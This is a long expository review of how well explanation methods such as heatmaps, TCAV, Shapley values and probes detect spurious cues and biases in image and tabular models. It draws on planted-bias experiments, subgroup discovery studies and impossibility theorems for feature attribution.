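The biases found so far are not a random sample of learned biases either. Many are marks that people can see and name at once, such as a source tag, a logo or a letter on an X-ray. These cues produce a bright spot on a heatmap and are easy to erase for a confirming test. DeGrave and colleagues also chose data in which they had good reason to expect bias. Cues that spread over the whole image, or that look medically sensible, are rarer among the reported cases. This could be because models seldom learn them or because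 people seldom find them. To measure how often explanations detect biases, researchers need models whose biases they already know, and the surest way to get such models is to introduce the biases themselves.

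## Experiments with biases planted on purpose

Attribution methods are hard to test mainly because people do not know which input features matter to a model, according to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019). In a planted-bias experiment, researchers know at least one feature that matters. They alter the training data so that a chosen cue goes with one answer, train a model, and check whether an explanation reveals the cue or whether a person looking at the explanation notices it. They can also train a second model on unaltered data and count false alarms.

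A model will not necessarily use a cue that has been added to its data. A network could ignore a watermark and rely on the medical features, even if the watermark matched the label perfectly. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) therefore also reassign labels, so that the original features predict less and the network cannot score well without the watermark. Alternatively, researchers can plant the cue, train the model and then test whether the model uses it.

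### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) took the second approach. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for diagnosing knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. They ask whether explanations would help her discover this.

The researchers used three image tasks: estimating bone age from X-rays of children's hands (five stages, from infancy to after puberty), grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. The cues were a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They paired each cue with a single class. In the bone-age task, for example, they pasted the tag onto every X-ray in the pre-puberty class.

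A paired-input test then certified each model. For a cue c and the class j that it went with in training, the score is

$$\text{score}(c,j)=P\bigl(f(x+c)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

Here f(x) is the class the model assigns to an image x without the cue, and x + c is the same image with the cue added. If the model puts 200 hand X-rays in stages other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 180 of them there, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model biased if it scored above 0.85, and normal only if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. Their comparison therefore leaves out models that rely on a cue only some of the time.

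The researchers tested four kinds of heatmap. The simplest shows the gradient for each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a black image to the real one, and Guided Backpropagation keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network. They also tested TCAV, which scores concepts that the user names, and influence functions, which rank training examples. They used two networks: a small one with six layers, and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time. The findings cover image models and explanation methods of that time, and the paper leaves open whether they extend to other kinds of data.

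### Known and unknown cues

An engineer who suspects the tag can pick out images with tags and look at the explanations for the right class. If she suspects nothing, she looks at whatever images she has, and these may not contain the cue the model uses. For example, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a small patch that the researchers had added to the training pictures. It often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A heatmap of one such mistake highlighted the sheep. The missing patch had caused the mistake, but a heatmap can only highlight what is in the picture.

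Adebayo and colleagues measured both situations, along with false alarms, by comparing pairs of heatmaps using a standard index of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high.

- For a known cue, they compared the biased model's heatmap of an image containing the cue with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue. A high value means that the method detects the cue.
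- For an unknown cue, they compared the biased model's heatmap of an image without the cue with the normal model's heatmap of the same image. A high value is bad here, because nothing in the biased model's heatmap would alarm anyone.
- For false alarms, they compared the two models' heatmaps of an image that contains the cue. A high value is bad again, because the normal model then looks as though it relied on the cue too.

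The bone-age results were as follows:

| Heatmap method | Tag, known | Tag, unknown | Tag, false alarm | Blur, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

The heatmaps picked up the tag when the researchers knew where to look, and the stripes gave similar results. But the false-alarm values of 0.51 to 0.68 mean that the normal models' heatmaps looked moderately similar to those of the biased models. The results were worse for the dog task, where the researchers also compared the normal model's heatmaps with the ideal one that highlights only the tag. With plain gradients the similarity was 0.76, slightly higher than the 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag, so by that measure a heatmap that highlighted the tag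 was hardly evidence of bias.

Guided Backpropagation scored best for known cues and worst for everything else involving the tag. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that heatmaps of this type barely depend on what the network's higher layers have learned. That would explain why Guided Backpropagation produced much the same heatmap for a biased model and a normal one.

All four methods failed on the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there. Across the three tasks, the known-cue values were between 0.13 and 0.35. A blurred background has no outline for a heatmap to highlight, and a person who saw a faint glow around a dog would have to guess that sharpness mattered.

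TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it too struggled with the blur. For the bone-age models, the researchers also tested six concepts that a radiologist would think of, all parts of the hand, such as the wrist. Their scores did not differ significantly between biased and normal models, so an engineer who tested only medically sensible concepts would have had no warning. Influence functions worked only if the engineer chose a test image with a tag; the most influential training images then tended to have tags as well. A method that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and was no use for the stripes or the blur.

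Some other experiments also show that knowing the cue does not guarantee that an explanation method will reveal it. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) planted 12 triggers in image classifiers and tested 16 attribution methods, which often failed to reveal the trigger even in images that contained it. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) describes the same results slightly more favorably, saying that most of the methods could roughly locate the trigger but did not beat a simple baseline.

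### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants looked at dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly chose who would receive a hint about possible spurious cues. A control condition showed the model's predictions without any explanation. These are the median ratings:

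| Explanation | Normal model, no hint | Biased model, no hint | Normal model, hint | Biased model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV was the only method that led people to reject the biased model, and only when they were also given a hint. TCAV may have worked because it scores a named concept, which is easier to act on than a bright patch in a picture. The hint alone was not enough, since people who received it but saw no explanation still gave the biased model a 4.

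"Ineffective" is a slightly harsh word for the first result, though. Every type of explanation lowered the biased model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. With influence functions, the normal model also got a 3, so those explanations may just have made people warier in general. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model kept its 4, so these participants seem to have noticed a problem with the biased model. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital whose staff felt lukewarm about a model might well go on using it.

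### Did the heatmaps contain a warning?

The weakest part of the paper is its conclusion about heatmaps and unknown cues. For three of the four methods, the unknown-cue similarity values for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42 across all three tasks, which is weak similarity by the paper's own rule. The biased model's heatmaps therefore looked different from the normal model's, even on images without a tag. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, produced maps that looked much the same for both models.

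Even so, the heatmaps might not have helped the engineer. Two networks that start training from different random settings can produce different heatmaps even if neither is biased, so the values are hard to interpret without knowing how much normal models differ. She also had no unbiased version of her model to compare it with.

Denain and Steinhardt supplied the missing baseline by measuring how much heatmaps differ among normal networks. They trained 12 normal networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and compared them with 24 faulty ones. For each faulty network, they divided the average distance between its heatmaps and the normal ones by the average distance among the normal ones. If the faulty network's heatmaps are 0.6 away from the normal ones, and the normal ones are 0.4 away from each other, the ratio is 1.5. A method counted as detecting a faulty network if this ratio,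 averaged over 50 ordinary test images, was higher than for any of the 12 normal networks.

The five methods they tested detected nearly all of the networks whose unusual training had lowered their accuracy, but an ordinary test would have caught most of those. None of the methods detected a network trained on photographs with blurred faces, or networks trained without pictures of one class. For four other networks, the researchers had printed the number of the correct class in the corner of 10 to 100 percent of the training images. Integrated Gradients detected all four, Guided Backpropagation two, and the other three methods one each. Six more networks had backdoors, which are hidden triggers of the kind an attacker might plant. Integrated Gradients detected one of them, while Caricatures, a method that draws an exaggerated picture of what a layer responds to, detected all six. So heatmaps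 can differ measurably because of a cue that is not in the picture. But which method shows the difference depends on the cue, and an auditor who does not know the cue cannot tell which method to choose.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply directly to Adebayo and colleagues, objecting that the three measures are hard to interpret. They show this with made-up explanations. In one toy task, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, where a perfect explanation would score 1.

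Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a second classifier. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 biased and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each, where guessing would be right half the time.

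| Explanation | Flat shapes (dSprites) | Rendered 3D scenes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

In the 3D scenes, the classifier was at least 98 percent accurate even on heatmaps of images that lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that a person could have used. They conclude that explanations often contain the information, but in a form people can't see.

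This corrects the 2022 result, but only to a limited extent. The classifier learned from 140 models labelled by whether they relied on that same cue. An auditor with that many labelled examples would already know what to look for. The cue was unknown only in that it was often missing from the image. The images were also far simpler than X-rays.

### Searching without naming a cue

A program might find traces of a bias even when people cannot see them. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, by Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), describes a search that starts from the model's mistakes and doesn't require anyone to name a cue. The search works on a trained image classifier and has four steps.

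1. The program takes the images that the model assigns to one class, such as waterbirds, cuts patches out of them and records the activity that each patch causes in a late layer.
2. It breaks this activity down into a few recurring patterns (ten in the bird experiment), which can add to one another but never cancel out. Each pattern is a candidate concept, and a person can look at the patches that activate it most.
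3. For every image that the model got wrong, it uses the gradient to calculate which change in the activity would push the model towards the right answer, and makes that change.
4. It records which concepts the change switched on or off.

The reasoning is that a waterbird the model has missed still has its bill and wings. What it probably lacks is water in the background, so the correction switches the "water" concept on. When the model mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the correction switches "water" off. The bias score of a concept k is the average of the two effects:

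$$S_k=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(E_{\text{missed}}+E_{\text{false}}\bigr)$$

E<sub>missed</sub> is the share of missed images in which the correction switches the concept on, minus the share in which it switches the concept off. E<sub>false</sub> is the reverse for images that the model wrongly put in the class. If the two values are 0.7 and 0.5, the score is 0.6. Vitry and colleagues flag every score above 0.55.

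They tried this on three standard datasets in which a cue goes with the label 95 percent of the time during training. In Waterbirds, which consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, the concepts above the threshold consistently showed background, and an automatic labelling program described them with words such as "bamboo" and "wave". In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender. No flagged concept there had a correlation above 0.4 with gender, and the patches showed features such as long hair, lips and eye make-up. Gender is spread over the whole face, so a method that works with patches splits it into pieces that an auditor would have to put together.

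To check whether the model used the flagged concepts, the researchers removed them from its activity. Accuracy on the worst-off group, such as waterbirds on land, rose from 45.9 to 63.8 percent for the birds and from 43.4 to 53.8 percent for the portraits. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7 and 45.4 percent, respectively. On the third dataset, handwritten digits in different colours, removing the flagged concepts did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

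The researchers also used the digits to test for false alarms, by training networks without any colour bias. The method still flagged 1.4 to 2.1 concepts per network on average, compared with 2.7 to 5.7 in biased networks. These false alarms had almost nothing to do with colour, but an auditor would still have to look at each one.

The search needs access to the model's internal activity and images with correct class labels, but no labels for the bias. The cue must also appear somewhere in those images, and the model must make enough mistakes for the search to use. The last requirement is hard to meet with a model like the tag reader in the invented pneumonia example, which makes few mistakes as long as the hospitals stay the same.

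### Finding groups of errors in medical images

Another approach looks for groups of similar images on which a model does badly, without examining the model's internals. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) tested it in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, using chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large public collection. They trained classifiers to detect a collapsed lung on data in which support devices, such as tubes, were correlated with healthy lungs (at 0.7). A program then sorted the test images into at most five groups by appearance, true label and the model's answer. It could also use the radiologist's report and the technical data stored with each image. The method therefore needs correct diagnoses, as well as reports or technical data to explain the groups.

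The researchers scored it by Precision@10, the share of a group's ten most typical images that belong to the planted problem group. For the support devices, the score was 0.57 with images alone and 0.64 with images and technical data. The gain is modest, since 0.47 of the misclassified images had the planted attribute without any grouping. The words that set the error group apart were more convincing, because in every run they included terms related to support devices, such as "tube" and "line".

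The method did better when the planted problem was a shortage of side-on X-rays in training, scoring 0.91 from the technical data alone. This is unsurprising, since those data record the angle of the view. The method did worst with mislabelled training images, where half the variants failed to beat the baseline.

These scores make the method look better than it is, for two reasons. Liu and colleagues made sure that 20 percent of each test set came from the problem group, and they reported only the highest-scoring of the five groups. They could pick that group because they knew the answer, while an auditor who didn't know it would have to examine all five.

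*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reached higher values, with Precision@10 between 0.78 and 0.83 for Waterbirds and between 0.84 and 0.92 for CelebA. On the same models, Domino, an earlier grouping method that Liu and colleagues built on, reached 0.62 to 0.72 for Waterbirds and 0.63 to 0.64 for CelebA. But CB-SLICE needs much more labelling because it works only on concept bottleneck models, which developers train with labels for a list of named concepts (112 parts of birds plus the background, for example). These models first predict the concepts and then derive the class from those alone, and a cue missing from the list may go unexplained.

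### From planted to natural biases

Planted cues are usually easier to find than natural ones. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used a similar grouping method on both. They first added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to chest X-rays, and the method correctly sorted the images into those with the tag, the lines, both or neither. They attributed this result to the strong influence the cues had by design.

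They then applied the method to a real collection of 223,228 X-rays and a model that detects enlarged hearts. The program needs diagnoses only to measure the model's accuracy in each group, not to form the groups. It found 15 groups, with accuracies from 0.61 to 0.92. Across groups based on recorded facts such as age, sex and viewing angle, accuracy ranged only from 0.80 to 0.94, which suggests the program found problems that the records did not show.

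However, part of this difference comes from the method. The program sorts images partly by the model's output, and the group at 0.61 consists almost entirely of images that the model classified as showing an enlarged heart. Bissoto and colleagues found no other property that explained it. Without that group, the lowest accuracy is 0.76, not far below the 0.80 from the records.

The group at 0.76 is more informative. The researchers repeatedly saw pacemakers in its images and suspect that the model relies on them. Nothing in the recorded data explained several other groups, even though this collection is unusually well documented. Those groups might reflect an unidentified spurious cue, a real medical difference, or chance. The researchers could check the planted tag against a known answer, but they have no such answer for the natural groups.

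A dataset with a planted cue can also contain cues that nobody planned. Konforti and colleagues noticed that the models they trained on Waterbirds classified about 80 percent of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain the errors. One group of misclassified landbirds had to do with size. About 94 percent of the birds labelled "medium size" in the data are waterbirds, and the model had apparently learned this too. A test that checks only for the background cue would not count this finding, and the researchers could judge such unplanned groups only by looking at them.

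Results also depend on which cue is planted. Researchers can plant only cues they think of, and they usually make them strong enough to dominate the model, whereas a natural cue may be weak and mixed up with real signs of disease. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared standard test datasets and found that the best methods for reducing a model's reliance on spurious cues in one dataset did poorly in another. A detection rate for "MGH" tags can't be assumed to hold for pacemakers, let alone for a cue nobody has imagined. Failures are more informative than successes, because a method that misses a strong planted blur is unlikely to find a fainter natural one, while a bright tag is easy to find.

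## What an explanation can prove in principle

A better explanation method might have found more of the planted cues. Other limits follow from what these methods measure, so even a perfect implementation would have them. These limits matter most when an explanation shows no unwanted bias and an auditor wants to treat that as evidence that the model has none.

### Features that always occur together

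Suppose a lender's records contain two yes-or-no features. Feature g is 1 if the applicant belongs to a certain ethnic group, and z is 1 if the applicant lives in a certain postcode. In every record z equals g, and half the applicants have the value 1. Three models calculate a risk score, one as z, one as g and one as (z + g)/2. For an applicant with z = g = 1, the Shapley values, with averages as replacement values, are:

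| Model | Risk score | Credit to postcode z | Credit to ethnicity g |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| g | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (z + g)/2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The three models make the same decision about each applicant in the records, yet ethnicity gets none, all or half of the credit. The attributions describe the three formulas correctly. But the model that uses only the postcode rejects the same people as the model that uses only ethnicity, so a score of zero for a protected feature does not show that a model is fair.

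The formulas all fit the data equally well. A training program that penalises large weights by their squares would produce (z + g)/2. If the lender deleted the ethnicity column, the program would produce z, and the attribution would show no reliance on ethnicity, without changing any decision for people in the records. The models differ only for people who are not in the records, such as a member of the group who moves to another postcode.

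Another version of Shapley values, which Popoola and Sheppard use in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), infers unknown features from the known ones. In the example, knowing the postcode then amounts to knowing the ethnicity. Whichever feature comes first raises the output from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25 in all three models. A model that never receives the applicant's ethnicity therefore has the same explanation as one that uses only ethnicity. Popoola and Sheppard warn that proxies such as postcode, occupation and credit history can receive credit that a causal analysis would assign to the protected attribute.

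A partial remedy is to interpret dependent features jointly, as *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends. Scored as a pair, z and g get 0.5 in all three models, which correctly shows that the decision depends on something tied to ethnicity. In real data, however, dozens of features may be loosely correlated with ethnicity and with one another, and someone has to decide which ones to group.

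*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes a test that avoids this choice. A second classifier tries to predict each person's group from the Shapley values alone. For the postcode model, the scores are +0.5 for members of the group and −0.5 for everyone else, so the classifier would predict perfectly and reveal the bias. The test can also catch a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the effects cancel out in the approval rates. But it requires records of who belongs to the group. It would presumably also flag a legitimate feature, such as income, that differs between groups, so a person still has to judge the result.

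A non-zero score for a feature also does not show that a model is unfair. Suppose an employment test understates people's ability by 10 points if they take it in a second language, as half of the applicants do. One model ranks applicants by their test score alone, and another adds 10 points for those who took the test in a second language. An explanation of the corrected model gives language a score of +5 for these applicants and −5 for the others. In the uncorrected model, language gets a score of zero. An auditor who looked for a zero would choose the uncorrected model, which passes on the test's bias.

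### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To draw the point for age 20, a program sets the age in every customer's record to 20, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the model's outputs. It then repeats this for the other ages. Huang and Hooker, who study insurance pricing, point out that this creates combinations of features that almost no real customer has, such as a young driver with decades of driving history.

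Suppose half of an insurer's customers are 20 years old and have driven for 2 years, and the other half are 60 and have driven for 40. The model predicts yearly claims of 900 dollars for each younger customer and 400 for each older one. At age 20, the plot averages the 900 with the model's output for 20-year-olds who have driven for 40 years. The training data contained no such people. If the model outputs 2,000 for them, the plot shows 1,450 at age 20, even though the model predicts 900 for every real 20-year-old.

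*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) explains that predictions for such combinations depend mostly on how the learning method extrapolates. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the plots for a case with two correlated features, and its results match earlier reports that the plots are unreliable when the correlation is strong. *General Pitfalls* notes that Shapley values can have the same problem. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much worse the model does, can have it too. Researchers have tried to fix permutation importance by shuffling values only in ways that preserve the correlations, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) cautions that this changes what the result means.

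### What attribution scores cannot settle

Attribution methods can disagree even about a single decision. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) applied four methods to a neural network's classification of one patient as diabetic. Plain gradients ranked a measure of family history highest. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's tool for estimating Shapley values, scored the patient's body-mass index as evidence against diabetes, while LIME and Integrated Gradients scored it as evidence for diabetes. The methods compare the patient with different alternatives, so contradictory scores can each be correct for the comparison being made.

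Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined a question that an auditor would actually ask: does the output change if this feature changes within a certain range? For example, the auditor may want to know whether a diagnosis is sensitive to the pixels of a watermark. The main theorem covers every method that has two properties:

- It is complete: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for a set of reference inputs.
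- It is linear: if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is what it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. A model with only one feature, x, shows why this causes trouble, because completeness alone determines that feature's score. Suppose the reference values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the auditor wants to explain the output at x = 5.

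| Model's output | Average output | Score at x = 5 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 | 0 | None |
| x | 5 | 0 | Output rises |
| 10 − x | 5 | 0 | Output falls |
| 5 up to x = 6, then climbing steadily to 10 | 6 | −1 | None |

A score of 0 can occur with no effect, a positive effect or a negative effect. The last model behaves exactly like the first one around x = 5 but gets a different score, because the score compares x = 5 with all the reference values, including distant ones. The auditor asked only about nearby values.

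The value 5 is a special case here, since it is also the average, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem can occur at any input. They consider every rule by which an auditor could turn a score into a verdict. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of detecting that a model depends on the feature, and its specificity is its chance of clearing a model that does not. Both refer to the worst case among all the models in question. The theorem then states that

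$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

An auditor who ignores the model and tosses a coin has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, which also add up to 1. So no rule based on these scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the feature can take many values around the case in question and that the reference inputs include values outside the range the auditor asks about. It also assumes that the models are flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are. The theorem therefore applies to features such as age, income or the brightness of a pixel, but not to a yes-or-no attribute such as membership of an ethnic group.

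The result also describes the worst case, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is more common. They proved that, for a family of very simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the model's slope in 25 to 50 percent of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the scores with how the networks actually responded to small changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat chance on images.

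The image result is less damaging to heatmaps than it seems, because the researchers tested single pixels and people don't read heatmaps pixel by pixel. A bright patch covering a whole hospital tag may be informative even if the individual pixel scores are not.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, which holds even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions that score groups of features, which supports the advice to read correlated features together.

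Some questions remain answerable. If a model is linear, the usual methods recover its behaviour. Gradients correctly show the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, an auditor can simply run the model on many altered inputs. For a single feature, the chance of detecting a dependence with n random trials is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here ε is the smallest change in the output that the auditor cares about, and δ is how far the feature may move. L limits the model's steepness, so the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature. If ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each trial has a 40 percent chance of revealing the dependence, and five trials have a 92 percent chance. The test never flags a model that ignores the feature.

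The number of model runs needed rises steeply with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting a ten-pixel watermark more than 90 percent of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. At the same rate of growth, twenty pixels would take over 200 million. Auditors of deep networks also seldom know L. But in practice, someone who suspects a watermark can erase it all at once, as in the paired-input tests.

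Popoola and Sheppard regard explanations as fair if people who are alike in everything relevant to the task get the same kinds of explanation, whatever their group. They argue that for any post hoc method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, there is a fair model and an unfair model with identical explanations. Such a method therefore cannot certify that a model is fair. The argument does not show that developers often produce such pairs by accident, and it does not cover white-box methods.

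Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a completely faithful explanation of a black-box model would be equal to the model itself. This is a good reason to expect every shorter explanation to leave something out, but what remains can still be true, just as a street map can be accurate without showing the trees.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

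In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 spots contain only noise and each has a 5 percent chance of passing the test, about 50 will pass.

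*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanation methods have a similar problem. It cites studies in which heatmaps still looked plausible after researchers replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones, and in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly readable features in language models with random parameters. A random network has learned nothing, so if an auditor would have found its heatmap just as convincing, the trained network's heatmap is weak evidence.

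The paper demonstrates this with probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property off a network's internal activity. The researchers fed film reviews to BERT, an older language model, and trained a probe on each layer to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then repeated the procedure with 100 randomised copies of the network, and the trained network's results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the copies at any layer. The probes on the copies had presumably picked up traces of words such as "awful", which are in the input text and remain detectable even after random processing.

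The proposed test counts how often a randomised network does at least as well as the trained one:

$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of randomised networks and k is the number that match or beat the trained one. If 7 of 100 do, p = 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty randomised networks are enough to get below that threshold if none of them matches or beats the trained one, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

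Some findings hold up under this test. The researchers also tried to read the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activity while it processed the place names. Much of this information was already present in the model's initial representation of the words, but the last layers of the trained model gave clearly better results than randomised ones. The comparison separates what the model has learned to compute from what was already in the input. Even then, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

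Multiple tests and weak comparisons are fairly easy to correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers it a more fundamental problem that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. In its smallest example, an input X is either 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the output is still correct, so A seems to be the whole mechanism. Switching off A instead makes B seem to be the whole mechanism. An auditor who switched off only one unit might conclude that it played no part. Forcing A to 1 when X is 0 makes the output 1, which shows that B is not the whole mechanism. Forcing B to 1 in the same case shows that A is not the whole mechanism either. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the competing explanations.

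The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the effect of a drug in a clinical trial. Researchers should state what question the explanation answers, how uncertain it is, and how it varies with the data and the random starting point. They should also test it against randomised networks or other suitable comparisons. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. Many of these checks take little compute because they need no retraining.

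The paper calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. An explanation that passes this test depends on something the network has learned, but that could be either the disease or the hospital tag. To search for biases, auditors also need sound networks for comparison, like the 12 normal ones that Denain and Steinhardt trained, but most don't have any.

### Explanations that fit some people better than others

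An explanation method can also be fairly accurate overall and much less accurate for one group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this for methods that imitate a complex model with a simple one. They checked how often the simple model's output agreed with the complex model's, a measure they call fidelity, and compared the result between groups. For LIME, the worst-served group fell below the overall average by these amounts:

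| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 2.0 points | 21.4 points |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.1 points | 0.9 points |

The gaps were small for logistic regression, probably because LIME's simple models are also linear. SHAP had no gaps when it used all the features, because its scores then add up to the model's output by design. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the number of features, as people often do to keep an explanation short.

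Popoola and Sheppard expect minorities to get less faithful explanations because their data lie in sparse regions, where simple approximations work badly. Balagopalan and colleagues found that the group with the least faithful explanations was not always the minority. The gaps between groups seem to arise partly because other features reveal a person's group. When Balagopalan and colleagues kept only ten features that revealed little about sex in the intensive-care data, the gaps in agreement fell to between 0 and 0.6 points for two methods that imitate the whole model at once.

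They also proved how such errors can distort an audit. Suppose a model approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, a gap of 20 points. A simple model built to explain it approves 55 percent of men and 50 percent of women, so the gap appears to be only 5 points. The simple model is 5 points too low for men and 10 points too high for women. The difference between these errors, 15 points, is the amount by which it understates the gap. If the errors were reversed, the explanation would make the model look less fair than it is.

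However, this distortion depends on the average error in each group, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If the simple model wrongly approves ten women and wrongly rejects ten other women, it makes twenty mistakes, but the approval rate for women stays correct. The measured gaps in average error were at most 4.9 points, far below the 21.4. The larger figure matters more to an individual who receives a wrong explanation than to an auditor who compares approval rates.

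Giving extra weight to cases the simple model got wrong reduced LIME's gaps for the neural networks on three of the four datasets, though gaps of one or two points sometimes remained. Balancing the groups in the data used to build the explanations did not reliably help. An auditor who relies on explanations therefore needs to know their fidelity for each group, and has to know who belongs to which group.

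### What a clean result is worth

These limits mean that a clean explanation is not proof, but it can still be evidence. Its value depends on how many biases the method would have caught. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 30 percent of models of some kind have a serious bias, and that 90 percent of the sound ones get a clean result. If c is the share of biased models that the method catches, the chance of bias after a clean result is

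$$P(\text{bias}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{0.3\,(1-c)}{0.3\,(1-c)+0.7\times 0.9}$$

For 1,000 models, 300 of them biased, this works out as follows:

| | Method catches 60% | Method catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Biased models with a clean result | 120 | 240 |
| Sound models with a clean result | 630 | 630 |
| Chance of bias after a clean result | 16% | 28% |
| Biased models with an alarm | 180 | 60 |
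| Sound models with an alarm | 70 | 70 |
| Chance of bias after an alarm | 72% | 46% |

The better method roughly halves the chance of bias, from 30 to 16 percent. The weaker one hardly changes it, although its reports look just as clean. If a method caught only 10 percent of biases, the chance would stay at exactly 30 percent, because its sensitivity of 10 percent and specificity of 90 percent would add up to 1, the level of guessing in the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues.

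A second method helps only if it misses different biases. If the 60 percent method were combined with an equally good one whose errors were independent, two clean results would lower the chance of a bias from 16 percent to about 8 percent. If both methods missed the same diffuse cues and raised the same false alarms, the chance would stay at 16 percent.

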